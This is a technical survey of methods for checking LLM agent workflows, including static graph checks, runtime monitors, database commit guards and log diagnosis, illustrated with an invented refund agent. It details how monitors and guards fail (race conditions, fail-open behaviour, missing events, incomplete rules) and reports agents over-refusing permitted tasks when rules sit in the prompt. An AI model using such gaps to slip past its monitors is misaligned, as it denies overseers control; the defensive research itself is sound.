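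The Agentproof tool finds the fault in the graph and reports a witness path, a concrete route to the fault. Here the path goes from the start through `classify`, `router` and `normal_handler` to `draft_response`, where the run gets stuck.

### Extracting the graph

Agentproof first turns a framework's own objects into a graph with typed nodes and edges. Older verification programs such as SPIN can check the same properties, but a developer has to describe the workflow again in the program's language, which took about 60 lines for an email workflow with eight nodes.

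Finding the nodes and edges is easier than working out what kind each node is. Agentproof identifies the LangGraph nodes where a person decides by looking for "human" in the node's name. In the invented refund workflow, it would classify `ask_staff` as a model call and report that no person is involved. Xavier and colleagues plan to look for LangGraph's `interrupt_before` and `interrupt_after` markers instead. That would probably still miss `ask_staff`, which pauses by calling `interrupt` inside the node. A developer can avoid the problem by writing the graph by hand and marking the human nodes, as in their example published with the package.

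In 27 test cases, Agentproof extracted every node and edge correctly. The tests used simplified stand-ins for the frameworks' objects, so they are weak evidence of how well extraction works on real code.

### Six structural checks

| Check | The graph passes if | Fault it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Exit reachability | A path leads from the entry to every exit | An exit that no run can reach |
| Reverse reachability | Every reachable node has a path to an exit | A cycle with no way out |
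| Dead ends | Every node except an exit has an outgoing edge | The unfinished email branch |
| Router edges | All edges out of a router are conditional | A fixed edge left over from an earlier version |
| Human gate | There is at least one human node | A workflow without human approval |
| Tool declaration | Every tool node names its tools | A node that could call anything |

The refund graph passes all six checks if Agentproof recognises `ask_staff` as a human node. Some of the checks guarantee less than their names suggest. Reverse reachability shows only that a run can end, so a graph in which an evaluator and optimiser could reject and revise forever would still pass. The human gate check requires only that a human node exists, so the refund graph passes even though two of its four paths don't go through `ask_staff`.

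An optional version of this check is stricter. The developer lists sensitive tools. Agentproof then removes all human nodes and searches the rest of the graph from the entry. If it can still reach a sensitive tool, some path leads there without passing through a human node. The refund graph would fail for `issue_refund`, although the shop's policy allows refunds without staff.

The router check could miss a leftover fixed edge from `set_amount` to `issue_refund`, because the check applies only to router nodes and the conditional edges in the LangGraph code start at `set_amount`, which is a model call.

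### Searching for a path that breaks a rule

Rules about order need a different method. The approval rule has an automaton with the states `waiting`, `approved` and `broken`. A program can combine it with the graph by searching through pairs of a node and a state. This is called a product construction:

```python
def find_violation(graph, rule):
    first = (graph.entry, rule.next(rule.start, label(graph.entry)))
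    parent = {first: None}
    queue = deque([first])
    while queue:
        pair = queue.popleft()
        node, state = pair
        if state == "broken":
            return path_to(pair, parent)       # witness path
        for successor in graph.successors(node):
            new = (successor, rule.next(state, label(successor)))
            if new not in parent:
                parent[new] = pair
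                queue.append(new)
    return None
```

The search never visits a pair twice, so it ends even if the graph contains cycles. The number of pairs is at most the number of nodes times the number of states, or 10 × 3 = 30 for the refund graph.

The graph contains no amounts, so any payment might exceed $100. Suppose, then, that `ok` is true at `review` and `big` is true at `issue_refund`. The search proceeds as follows:

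| Edges followed | Pairs reached |
|---|---|
| 0 | (`start`, waiting) |
| 1 | (`find_order`, waiting) |
| 2 | (`read_policy`, waiting) |
| 3 | (`set_amount`, waiting) |
| 4 | (`check_limit`, waiting) |
| 5 | (`review`, approved) and (`issue_refund`, broken) |

The witness path goes directly from `check_limit` to `issue_refund`. A run takes that edge only for refunds of $100 or less, which need no approval, so this is a false alarm. Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that the search treats every conditional edge as possible, but they did not measure how many false alarms result.

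The shop could remove this alarm by splitting the payment tool. A new tool, `issue_small_refund`, would reject any amount above $100 in its own code, and `check_limit` would send small refunds to it. Only `issue_refund` would then count as `big`, and every path to it would pass through `review`. If a developer later added an edge from `set_amount` to `issue_refund`, the search would find a real violation.

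The search still shows only that a run visits `review` before a large payment, not that the reviewer approves it. If a developer connected the "rejected" edge to `issue_refund` by mistake, the graph would pass the check. To catch this, the shop could add a node that a run enters only after an approval, and make `ok` true there instead. In Agentproof, the new node would have to be a tool node, because Agentproof labels other nodes only by their kind and would give `review` and `set_amount` the same label.

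The guarantee also covers only one path at a time. Suppose the shop forbids giving a customer both a refund and a replacement, but a graph starts both in the same super-step. No single path contains both nodes, so the search would miss the violation, even though every run would issue both.

### A rule that asks for approval too late

Even a correct search is only as useful as the rule. One of the 15 rules that Xavier and colleagues wrote to test Agentproof is called "Deploy approval":

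```
tool:deploy -> F tool:approve
```

They link it to the change management requirements in SOC 2, a set of auditing criteria. The formula is presumably meant to prevent anyone from deploying software without prior approval. But in Agentproof's language, it requires an approval between each deployment and the next. The automaton reports a violation only if a second deployment comes before that approval.

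| Run | Approved beforehand? | Agentproof's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| approve, deploy | Yes | No violation |
| deploy, approve | No | No violation |
| deploy | No | No violation |
| deploy, deploy | No | Violation at the second deployment |

If only one node deploys and the graph has no cycle, no run can break the rule. But under the formula's usual meaning in temporal logic, the first run would break it, because no approval comes after the deployment.

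The intended rule is that no deployment happens until an approval. A developer can't write this directly in Agentproof's language, which has an "until" form but allows "not" only in rules that ban an event completely. During a run, the harness could work around this by tagging every event other than a deployment as `not_deploy`, and the rule would be `not_deploy U tool:approve`. The static search doesn't have these tags because it works from node kinds and tool names.

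All 15 rules can be written in the language. Xavier and colleagues offer this as evidence that the language covers practical needs, but acknowledge that the same team designed the language and wrote the rules. The deployment rule shows that a rule can be written in the language without expressing what its author seems to have wanted.

### The 18 test workflows

Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows they wrote themselves, with 5 to 12 nodes each. Five had structural defects: two had dead ends, one had an exit that no run could reach, one had fixed edges leaving a router, and one had a tool node without declared tools. Ten of the 18 had no human node.

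These numbers don't estimate how often real workflows are faulty, because Xavier and colleagues deliberately included known mistakes and so largely set the defect rate themselves. They state this clearly, although their conclusion refers to defects in "real-world agent workflow patterns". Not all ten missing human nodes are faults, since some of the workflows did low-risk tasks. The check had a precision of 0.75 with one false positive, which implies that three of the ten are clear faults and six are arguable.

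The benchmark does give an example of why searching every path is useful. Xavier and colleagues also checked the rules on ten random traces from each workflow. For two common kinds of rule, the static search found all the violations that appeared in the traces. It also found a violation that did not appear in them, a missing human review after an email draft.

Speed is unlikely to be a problem. The structural checks took 0.04 milliseconds on an artificial graph with 50 nodes and 105 milliseconds on one with 5,000. These timings don't include the search for rule violations, but the largest search on the 18 workflows involved only 24 pairs.

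Dantas and colleagues give the evidence for fast detection of structural defects their lowest certainty grade, "Very Low", because it comes from one study of 18 workflows. The algorithms are standard, so the uncertainty is mainly about how well workflow graphs can be extracted from real code and how many useful faults the checks would find there.

### Why free agent loops fail

Because the graph of a free agent loop permits any sequence of tool calls, the search for a violation of the approval rule ends almost immediately, with this witness path:

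```
start --> model --> issue_refund
```

Most other rules about order fail in the same way. A limit of one refund per run fails because the path can go back through the model to `issue_refund` a second time. A rule that the agent must read the policy before paying fails because the path can skip `read_policy`. A rule about tool calls passes only if no sequence could break it. For example, a ban on a tool that the loop doesn't have would pass, but checking it provides little information.

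These alarms differ from the one about the $100 threshold, where code prevented the bad path but the graph didn't include the condition. In a free loop, only the prompt discourages the agent from paying first, and a graph check can't take the prompt into account.

One solution is to replace some of the model's choices with fixed edges. The shop could leave the investigation to a loop and move the payment outside it:

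```
start --> model --> review -- approved --> issue_refund --> end
            |          |                                     ^
            |          +------------- rejected --------------+
            +<--> find_order
            +<--> read_policy
```

The model can still look up orders and read the policy any number of times, but every path to the payment now passes through `review`, so the reviewer has to check small refunds too. Alternatively, the shop could keep the free loop and have the harness block `issue_refund` until the log contains an approval. The model could request a payment at any time, but a request made before approval would have no effect.

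Dantas and colleagues argue, without giving a figure, that static checks don't suit most deployed agents because these agents plan as they go. But most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used structured workflows, so static checks may still be useful to many companies.

If a model writes the workflow, a program can check it before using it. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026), a survey of methods for improving workflows, describes MermaidFlow, a system that applies such checks while it searches for a good design. Agentproof's structural checks would be fast enough to run on a new graph for every request. But if the graph changes during a run, the earlier check no longer applies and the harness has to check the new version.

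### Conditions on every step

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models rarely make structural errors when writing workflows, so structural checks may find few mistakes. Its system therefore also checks whether each step receives the information it needs. The system uses Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, and has three layers.

**Structure.** The first layer resembles Agentproof's structural checks but also covers data. Each node lists the variables it reads and writes, with their types. If a node reads a variable, the workflow must supply it at the start or an earlier node must write it. In one faulty workflow, four parallel branches each saved search results, but no step passed them back to the main workflow, so the merging step could not read them.

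The check passes if at least one earlier node writes the variable, even if some paths skip that node. For example, if `write_reply` needs a payment number from `issue_refund`, the check would pass even though the number doesn't exist when the staff member rejects the refund.

**Preconditions and postconditions.** In the second layer, a precondition is what must be true before a step runs, and a postcondition is what the step should make true. Lean checks that the postconditions of earlier steps satisfy every precondition. In one workflow, a step returned a list called `snippets`, but the step that wrote the answer needed fields called `passages` and `summary`. The check failed because no earlier step produced those fields.

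Other conditions concern the conversation history or the workflow as a whole. In one coding workflow, the instructions repeatedly referred to earlier findings, but every step ran without the history. In a workflow for multiple-choice questions, the judgements had to be independent, but the step that judged each answer could read the verdicts on the previous ones.

The third layer checks the postconditions against the trace of a recorded run to find where the run went wrong. Lean evaluates the precise conditions, Python programs check others, such as whether a link works, and a language model judges those stated only in ordinary language.

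A language model also writes the conditions, based on each step's instructions. Wang and colleagues reviewed 1,460 of them by hand and found 36 mistakes, or 2.5%. Correcting the mistakes did not change whether any workflow passed. Of the 1,460 conditions, 158 needed a language model's judgement.

### What the proof guarantees

The second layer has no run to examine, so it needs an assumption about what the model will do. Wang and colleagues call it LLMExec. For a step s that starts in state e, it says:

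pre(s, e) → there is a state e′ such that post(s, e, e′).

The formula means that if the precondition holds, at least one possible result meets the postcondition. It doesn't guarantee that the model will produce such a result. For `set_amount`, it means that a correct amount is possible, which is true even in the run where the model wrote $140.

The axiom printed in the paper is also too broad. It applies to any step a user can define, including one whose postcondition is always false. For such a step, the axiom would imply that an impossible state exists, and Lean can prove any statement from that contradiction. This flaw does not necessarily affect the published example, where Lean proves the workflow sound by computing a yes-or-no check of the listed conditions.

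A successful check of this kind guarantees that every step will start with its preconditions satisfied, provided that every step meets its postconditions and no later step undoes what an earlier one established. The second assumption is necessary because the example never removes facts from its list of established facts. The check does not guarantee that the model meets the postconditions, that the preconditions and postconditions describe the task correctly, or that the final result is right.

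Suppose the shop gave `set_amount` the postcondition "the amount equals the price of the returned items" and made this a precondition of `issue_refund`. The workflow would pass the check because the two conditions match. The agent could still refund $140 for a $60 item, because the proof only assumes that the model's output satisfies the postcondition. After the run, the third layer could compare $140 with $60 and identify `set_amount` as the faulty step.

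This works only if the condition is specific enough. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a coding agent had to verify its bug fix, and the postcondition required only that the evidence be a non-empty string. Lean marked the postcondition as satisfied although two tests had failed. The third layer rejected the step only because it also had the test results. It attributed the failure to the verification step, even though the agent had written the incomplete fix earlier.

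### Results for Lean4Agent

To test whether the second layer identifies better workflows, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 40 workflows. For each of two benchmarks, they randomly chose three workflows that passed the check and three that failed, then ran them with five models.

| Benchmark | Passing workflows (%) | Failing workflows (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hard software bugs | 58.3 | 43.5 |
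| 100 questions about AI papers | 36.6 | 27.5 |

The passing workflows have a higher average with every model. The 95% confidence intervals for the two differences are 10.0 to 19.6 points and 5.7 to 13.1 points. However, these intervals seem to reflect variation between problems, not between workflows. With only three workflows in each group, one unusually good or bad workflow could change the average considerably.

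Whether a workflow passes also depends partly on the researchers' ideas of good design. Of the 40 workflows for questions about papers, 21 failed. When Wang and colleagues removed the conditions on the workflow as a whole, such as requiring a unified final judgement, only eight still failed.

Repairing the faults gives better evidence that they matter. When Wang and colleagues gave the steps of one failing coding workflow access to the conversation history, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 52% to 62% and GLM-5's from 48% to 60%. In a failing workflow for questions about papers, they passed the reasons for each judgement to the final step, and GLM-5's score rose from 22% to 43%. The coding gains amount to five more successes out of 50 bugs for GPT-5.2 and six for GLM-5, so their exact size is uncertain.

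To see whether a language model could find the same faults without Lean, Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-5.5 to rate the workflows. For questions about papers, it gave the workflows that passed the Lean check 7, 6 and 2 points and those that failed 3, 2 and 2. For coding, it gave the passing workflows 2, 0 and 8 and the failing ones 4, 5 and 8. The Lean check therefore seems to have added something on the coding tasks, but twelve workflows are too few to establish how much.

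Wang and colleagues also used the third layer to improve workflows after failed runs. A model received the diagnosis, rewrote the faulty instructions and tried the same problem again. These rewrites, together with others made without the formal diagnosis, raised the average success rate on the software bugs from 56.9% to 64.4%. Part of the gain may come from the extra attempts and the test results, which a company would not always have.

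The comparison on questions about papers is fairer, because neither method received test results. On 20 questions that the models first got wrong, rewriting with the formal diagnosis solved about 22% on average, compared with about 15% without it.

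## Checking rules while the agent runs

A monitor can catch the $140 refund during the run by comparing the amount with the shop's records. The amount doesn't exist until the model generates it, so a check of the workflow graph can't catch the refund.

### The path of one tool call

Suppose the invented shop enforces its approval rule and the rule that limits refunds to the price of the returned items. At step 5 of the failed run, the model requests a refund of $140. With a monitor, the harness would handle the request like this:

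1. The harness holds the request instead of executing it.
2. An adapter, the code that connects the harness to the monitor, turns the request into an event with the tool's name, the order number and the amount. It adds two facts from the shop's records: the returned items cost $60, and the shop has refunded nothing on this order so far.
3. The monitor checks the event against each rule's current state. The request passes the approval rule, because the reviewing model approved it at step 4. It breaks the returned-items rule, because 0 + 140 is more than 60.
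4. A decision policy combines the verdicts. In this shop, one rejection is enough to block a call.
5. The harness drops the request and returns a reason to the model, such as "Rejected: the returned items on this order cost $60."

If the model then requests $60, the harness makes the payment. The result becomes another event, which raises the refunded total to $60.

In ContrAgent, the system by Xiao and colleagues, a rule can also make the monitor redirect a call to a safer alternative or escalate it to a person.

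The monitor must not count the blocked $140 as a payment, or it would also reject the correct $60. Ferrando describes a related mistake, in which a monitor stays in its "broken" state after one bad request and blocks all later requests. Resetting the monitor after each rejection does not always work, because it could erase approvals that are still valid. ContrAgent removes only the rejected call from its record.

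### What a check can prevent

A check after the payment can raise an alarm, but by then the customer has the money and the shop has to ask for it back. Some facts are only available afterwards, such as whether the payment record shows the requested amount, so the shop needs checks both before and after the payment.

Ferrando proves that a monitor prevents every forbidden effect under four conditions. For the refund rule, they are:

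- Every refund passes through the check.
- The harness completes one check and payment before starting the next.
- The monitor rejects every refund that would break the rule.
- A rejection, or a failure of the monitor itself, stops the payment.

If a separate store-credit tool also pays customers back, the shop has to connect it to the monitor too. If the harness checks two $60 refunds at the same time, both can pass because neither payment is in the records yet, and the customer gets $120. When a monitor crashes or takes too long, a "fail-open" system lets the call through and a "fail-closed" system blocks it. Failing closed seems right for payments, although a monitor outage would stop all refunds.

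Missing events can cause false alarms too. In one of Ferrando's tests, an agent received approvals in LangGraph and sent reports through a separate tool server. With events from both, the monitor blocked all six unsafe requests and allowed both safe ones. It blocked all eight when it received events only from the tool server, because it had no record of the approvals.

Intercepting a tool call adds little time. A call took 0.30 milliseconds with no monitor attached, 0.57 with one and 1.17 with eight. These monitors returned an answer immediately, so the figures exclude the time needed to evaluate real rules.

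### AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for rules with a trigger, a list of conditions and a response. The shop's approval rule could look like this:

```
rule @large_refund
trigger
    issue_refund
check
    amount_above_100
    !reviewer_approved
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

AgentSpec responds only if every condition is true. Each condition is a Python function that can use the user's request and the run so far. AgentSpec connects to LangChain before an action, after its result and when the agent finishes. It can stop the run, ask a person, perform a predefined action, or tell the model which rule it broke and have it plan a different action.

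Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on RedCode-Exec, a set of 750 risky requests to a coding agent. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. The researchers inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 (17%) harmless and let them run. The paper's headline figure is that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions. The 333 flagged programs are 79% of the 422, or 91% excluding two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the flaw.

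That test had no ordinary requests, so it doesn't show how often the rules would interrupt normal work. A test with household robot tasks from SafeAgentBench included safe tasks as well as hazardous ones. With rules, the agent carried out none of the hazardous tasks, compared with up to 79% in a category without them. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios with Apollo, a self-driving system, the vehicle obeyed the traffic laws in every run with rules.

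People wrote these rules for risks they already knew about. OpenAI's o1 model also wrote rules, which caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the robot, they missed 29% of the hazards, and about 4% of the alarms were false.

### Agent-C

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that checks rules as part of generating a tool call. Its rules cover the order of calls, and it can also query the tools' data. One rule for a retail agent requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card.

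Agent-C handles each call as follows:

1. The model generates a tool name and arguments, and Agent-C checks that each argument has the right type.
2. Agent-C fetches the data that the rules need, such as the original payment method.
3. It adds the proposed call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into a logical formula.
4. A solver, a program that determines whether a formula can be true, checks whether the run could still continue without breaking a rule.
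5. If it could, the harness executes the call. If not, Agent-C discards the call and the model generates another.
6. After a set number of failed attempts, Agent-C records an error message that the model receives in its next input.

The solver therefore runs after the call is complete but before the harness executes it. With open models, Agent-C can go back to the start of the call and continue from there. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't provide the token probabilities this requires, so for their models Agent-C must resend the whole prompt. In a test with Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, going back instead of starting over reduced the discarded output from 257 tokens per model call to 18 and raised the success rate from 36.5% to 42.1%.

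The main test used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. Agent-C's compliance with the policies was 100% for every model. The table compares its success rate with that of the same models without checks.

| Model and tasks | Complied, no checks (%) | Succeeded, no checks (%) | Succeeded, Agent-C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7 | 25.5 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3 | 17.3 | 35.8 |
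| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9 | 71.0 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 | 38.0 | 42.8 |

A run counts as a success only if the agent completes the task and obeys the policy. Some unchecked runs counted as failures may have completed the task but broken a rule, so the gains don't necessarily mean that Agent-C helped the models finish more tasks. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 are also more than a year old, and current models may break fewer rules on their own.

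The 100% figure follows largely from the design, because Agent-C blocks any call that would break its rules. The figure is good evidence that the enforcement works, but not that the rules match the company's policy. The proof of compliance covers only runs that end normally, and a run can end in an error state with a required action still missing.

Kamath and colleagues also wrote the policies as AgentSpec rules and tested them with Qwen3-32B. On retail tasks, AgentSpec reached 84.1% compliance and 37.4% success. On airline tasks, it reached 79.3% compliance, which was lower than Agent-C's, and 38.7% success, which was slightly higher.

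With Qwen3-32B, tasks took an average of 333 seconds without checks, 409 with AgentSpec and 480 with Agent-C. AgentSpec's checks take milliseconds, so most of its extra 76 seconds probably came from additional model calls.

### First-order monitors on recorded runs

False alarms are hard to measure on a benchmark where every request is risky. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, used recorded runs that include ordinary tasks. They converted the runs into events and checked them with the first-order monitor MonPoly. They did not run any agents during the study, so they could not measure task success under enforcement.

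Five generic rules required approval before the agent could delete something, switch off a protection, move money, send data out, or change a device or setting. The main results come from AgentDojo, a security benchmark, with GPT-4o as the agent's model.

| AgentDojo tasks | Successful attacks flagged (%) | Harmless runs flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4 | 79.2 |
| Slack | 63.9 | 15.4 |
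| Workspace | 62.9 | 21.7 |
| Travel | 16.5 | 11.1 |
| All four | 70.1 | 29.3 |

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) cites the 29.3% false-alarm rate, which matches the original study. The rules fired on 36 of 123 harmless runs (95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%). Across 22 models, the rate ranged from 16.7% to 34.8%. The rules flagged 71.8% of the 483 recorded attacks in STAC, which contains no harmless runs.

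The high false-alarm rate is mostly due to missing approvals. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so nobody can approve a later action. A rule against unapproved transfers therefore flags every transfer, including the ones the user asked for. In τ-bench, where users answer questions along the way, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contained explicit permission before the agent changed anything. The same rules might cause fewer false alarms there, but the study did not measure this.

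The results also depend on how events are labelled. The program labelled actions by keywords in the tools' names, and at first it labelled looking up past transactions as moving money and some Slack tools as approvals. After Kekatos and colleagues corrected these errors, detection rose from 61.6% to 70.1% and false alarms fell from 31.7% to 29.3%. With labels based on a hand-checked list of tools, both rates were higher, with detection at 79.9% and false alarms at 43.9%.

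More specific rules helped somewhat. In banking, flagging only transfers to payees absent from earlier account data, instead of all unapproved transfers, reduced false alarms from 44.0% to 24.0%, but detection also fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false alarm rates come from only 25 harmless GPT-4o runs, but the reduction held across models. Of 700 harmless runs, the narrower rule cleared 75 that the general rule had flagged and flagged no new ones.

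For a company, the number of false alarms also depends on how rare harmful runs are. If a fraction p of runs is harmful and the rules flag a fraction d of harmful runs and f of harmless ones, the share of alarms that are real is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

With d = 0.701, f = 0.293 and p = 0.01, about 2.4% of alarms would concern a harmful run. In 10,000 runs, staff would receive about 2,970 alarms, only 70 of them for harmful runs. Kekatos and colleagues consider the generic rules suitable for choosing runs for human review, but not for blocking calls.

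MonPoly processed at least 52,000 events per second, so speed would not prevent live use. In 52.4% of the successful attacks, a rule fired before the harmful call, and in another 17.7% it fired at that call. Firing at the call would still be in time if the harness held the call until the check was complete.

### Guards at the moment of writing

A check can also become outdated before the action takes effect. Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the tools' data, but a staff member could refund the same item by phone just after the monitor has approved the agent's refund. A commit guard prevents a duplicate payment by making the final check part of the database write:

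```sql
UPDATE orders
SET refunded = refunded + 60
WHERE id = '1042'
  AND refunded + 60 <= returned_value;
```

If the other refund is already in the database, this statement changes nothing, and the harness must not send the payment. If the colleague only added a note to the order, the refund is still correct and should go through.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether guards can tell such changes apart. They scripted 16 kinds of operation on a PostgreSQL database, such as deleting a file or granting a role, and changed the data just before the agent's write. Each guard made 3,520 decisions, 1,600 of them after a harmless change.

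| Guard | Blocks the write if | Harmless changes blocked (%) | Safely completed, all cases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Anything in the database's tracked state has changed | 100 | 29.0 |
| Version | The record's version number has changed | 80 | 38.1 |
| Condition | The facts that make the action safe no longer hold | 0 | 74.4 |

None of the three guards allowed an unsafe write in this test, whereas 45.5% of writes were unsafe without a guard. However, 54.5% of tasks were completed safely without a guard, more than with the global or version guard. The condition guard's safe-completion rate is higher partly because a task also counts as complete if another process has already produced the right result.

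Checking the data and then writing in a separate step was no better than having no guard when the data changed between the two steps. Randomly timed changes fell in that gap much less often, and at most 0.2% of writes were unsafe.

The condition guard works only if its conditions are complete. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the conditions did not cover, and the guard let all five through. The version guard stopped three of them because the record had changed. A cruder guard can therefore stop some mistakes that nobody wrote a rule for, but it also raises many more false alarms. The researchers chose the mix of harmful and harmless changes, so the percentages are not estimates for real databases.

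The harness should also supply the version number itself. In a replay of 3,456 proposals from three small models, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes when the guard used the number the model had written, and none did when it used the number the harness had recorded. The median write was no slower with the condition guard (0.19 milliseconds) than without any guard (0.22 milliseconds).

### Blocking and finishing the task

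A fair test has to include both permitted and forbidden tasks, because a system that blocks everything is perfectly safe but useless. Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent this way on SOPBench, which covers seven kinds of customer service. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measured success as the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and safety as the share of forbidden tasks that did not go through.

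| Method | Success (%) | Safety (%) | Extra time per task (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91 | 32 | – |
| Rules in the prompt | 64 | 94 | 0.905 |
| Second model judges each call | 24 | 98 | 1.34 |
| ContrAgent | 90 | 98 | 0.135 |

The judging model was as safe as ContrAgent but blocked most permitted tasks. Putting the rules in the prompt also made the agent refuse too much, especially with ten or more rules, when it completed only 18% of the permitted tasks. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, safety fell to 45% with rules in the prompt but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent, although ContrAgent's success rate fell to 68%.

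These are favourable conditions, because Xiao and colleagues built the rules from the benchmark's own procedures. They also replayed recorded runs from 23 models. The rules flagged fewer than 1% of the safe runs for 19 of the models, and 4.5% at worst. They caught between 54.7% and 100% of the unsafe runs, depending on the model. The lowest detection rate was for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is hard to reconcile with the same model's 98% safety in the live test.

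Still, the difference from the generic rules is large. If 1% of runs were again harmful, and the rules caught 75% of those and fired on 1% of harmless runs, 43% of the alarms would be real, compared with 2.4% for the generic rules.

### After a block

Whether a block ruins a permitted task depends partly on how the agent responds. With ContrAgent, success on SOPBench's health-care tasks fell from 90% to 83% because the agent did not try again after a block, even though it received the reason and was free to retry.

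Other agents repeat a request that can't succeed. Zheng and colleagues varied the message that four small open models received after a guard blocked a request, in 1,839 cases where no retry would have been safe. When the message contained only a notice that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the data, the models retried in 48.2% of cases. With current data, the retry rate fell to 26.6%. It fell to 5.2% when the message also explained that a required condition had failed, and to 1.6% when it named the condition and its current value. The guard stayed in place throughout, so these retries would have wasted time without causing harm.

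For the refund agent, the message "Rejected: the returned items on this order cost $60" is therefore likely to work better than "Rejected: the order has changed." The harness should still limit attempts, and the shop could pass the request to a staff member when the agent reaches the limit.

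## Log diagnosis and invariants compared

A monitor that blocks the $140 refund saves the shop money, but a developer still has to find out why the agent requested $140. The failed run passes the approval rule. The amount rule, which limits refunds to the price of the returned items, stops the payment at step 5, but its verdict doesn't show that the wrong figure first appeared at step 3. The log records step 3 and the prices the model had received by then. But without the amount rule, nobody would have a reason to read the log until the shop had lost the money.

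### The same questions for both approaches

| Question | Diagnosis from the log | Invariants and other rules |
|---|---|---|
| What must someone know in advance? | Nothing about the failure, but the harness must record enough detail | The required property, and where to find the data for checking it |
| When does it act? | After the run | Before, during or after the run |
| Which failures can it find? | Any that left evidence in the log, once someone knows that the run failed | Violations of the written rules |
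| What does it cost? | Reading time or model calls for every failed run | Work to write and maintain each rule, then usually very little per check |
| How does it go wrong? | It blames the wrong step | It raises false alarms, or the rule is wrong or missing |
| What does a negative result mean? | Nobody found the cause, which may still be there | The run broke none of the rules, which may not cover the task |

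When a static check finds no violation of a rule, that result covers every path in the graph, assuming the graph matches the code, while the same result from a monitor covers only the run it observed.

Log diagnosis and invariants can support each other. A blocked request gives a developer a place to start reading the log before the shop has paid anything. Developers can also run new rules over old logs, as Sankar and colleagues did with τ²-bench runs that had no guard. Their rules would have denied 312 calls as invalid, 187 because of their timing or order, and only 13 for lack of authority. The last number is probably too low because the replay could not check whether the customer had consented.

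### How AgentRx works

AgentRx, a Microsoft system from February 2026, uses rules to diagnose logs. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, describe five stages:

1. Software converts the log of a failed run into a common format.
2. A language model writes constraints. It derives global ones from the tool schemas and the company's policy, and dynamic ones from the task and the trace up to each step.
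3. Each constraint has a guard, a condition that determines whether it applies to a step. If it does, AgentRx checks the constraint.
4. AgentRx records every violation with its step number and the evidence for it.
5. A judging model receives the task, the trace and the violations, and in some versions a checklist of questions about each type of failure. It names the critical step and the type of failure.

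In symbols, a constraint C has a guard G and an assertion Φ. Its result at step k is

- "skip" if G(k) = 0,
- Φ(k), which is either "satisfied" or "violated", if G(k) = 1.

Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* gives two examples of constraints: a tool must return valid JSON, and the agent must not delete data without the user's confirmation.

Some constraints are short programs. In one τ-bench run, the agent miscounted the T-shirt options in a product list. AgentRx generated a Python function that counted the available options in the tool's output and compared the result with the agent's number. The function looks for a number directly before the word "available" or, if there is none, takes the first number in the message. If the agent had written "For order 1042, 11 options are available", the function would have compared 1042 with the true count and reported a false violation.

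A language model checks the constraints that need interpretation, such as whether the user agreed to a change. Its instructions are to discard any criterion with unclear evidence and to return "pass" if no criteria remain. A pass can therefore mean there was too little evidence to decide.

For the refund run, AgentRx could derive the amount rule from the shop's policy and record a violation at step 5. A dynamic constraint could also check the "$140 is due" at step 3 against the price of item B. The judge would then choose between two violations, and step 3 would be the better answer because correcting it would have prevented the one at step 5.

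### The judge can override a violation

The judge has to select the first step whose violations are enough to explain the failure. It can reject any of the violations, and its prompt includes a warning that some may be false alarms or irrelevant. A false alarm therefore does less damage in diagnosis than in a monitor, where it would block a legitimate payment.

Violations can still mislead the judge, as two examples from Barke and colleagues show. In the first, a database query failed because the agent could not reach the server, but most of the recorded violations concerned the choice of query and server cluster, suggesting a malformed call instead of a connection problem. In the second, an agent wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a PDF and planned its next steps accordingly. A safety filter blocked the run much later, at step 51, and the judge identified that block as the cause. The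 violation was real, but it resulted from the earlier mistake.

AgentRx has an optional stage in which a model removes constraints that are likely to cause false alarms. This stage could help in the first example but not in the second, where the violation was real.

### The failed runs and their labels

The current benchmark has 170 failed runs. The annotators spent 62.5 hours on them, about 22 minutes per run, and agreed with a kappa of 0.89. The February version had 115 runs from three sources: τ-bench's retail tasks, Magentic-One, and incident investigations by Flash, a multi-agent system that follows troubleshooting guides. The current version adds a fourth set, RelWork.

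Annotators first marked every failure in a run. They then worked backwards from the end to the earliest failure from which the agent did not recover, and labelled it critical. This definition depends on what happened in the run, whereas those in Who&When and TraceElephant depend on what could have happened. In one Who&When run, the original label is step 3, where a browsing agent could not open some documents. The system recovered by switching to another agent, so Barke and colleagues chose step 33, where that agent tried to read a file that did not exist. In the refund run, the critical failure under their definition is step 3, since the agent never corrected the $140.

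Separating critical failures from others matters most in long runs. The 44 Magentic-One runs contained 295 failures, nearly seven per run, while the 42 Flash runs contained 52.

### Which failures a rule could catch

The next table shows the types of critical failure in the 115 runs of the February version. In the last column, the author estimates whether a rule written before the run could detect the failure, even if it could not prevent it. This classification is not part of AgentRx.

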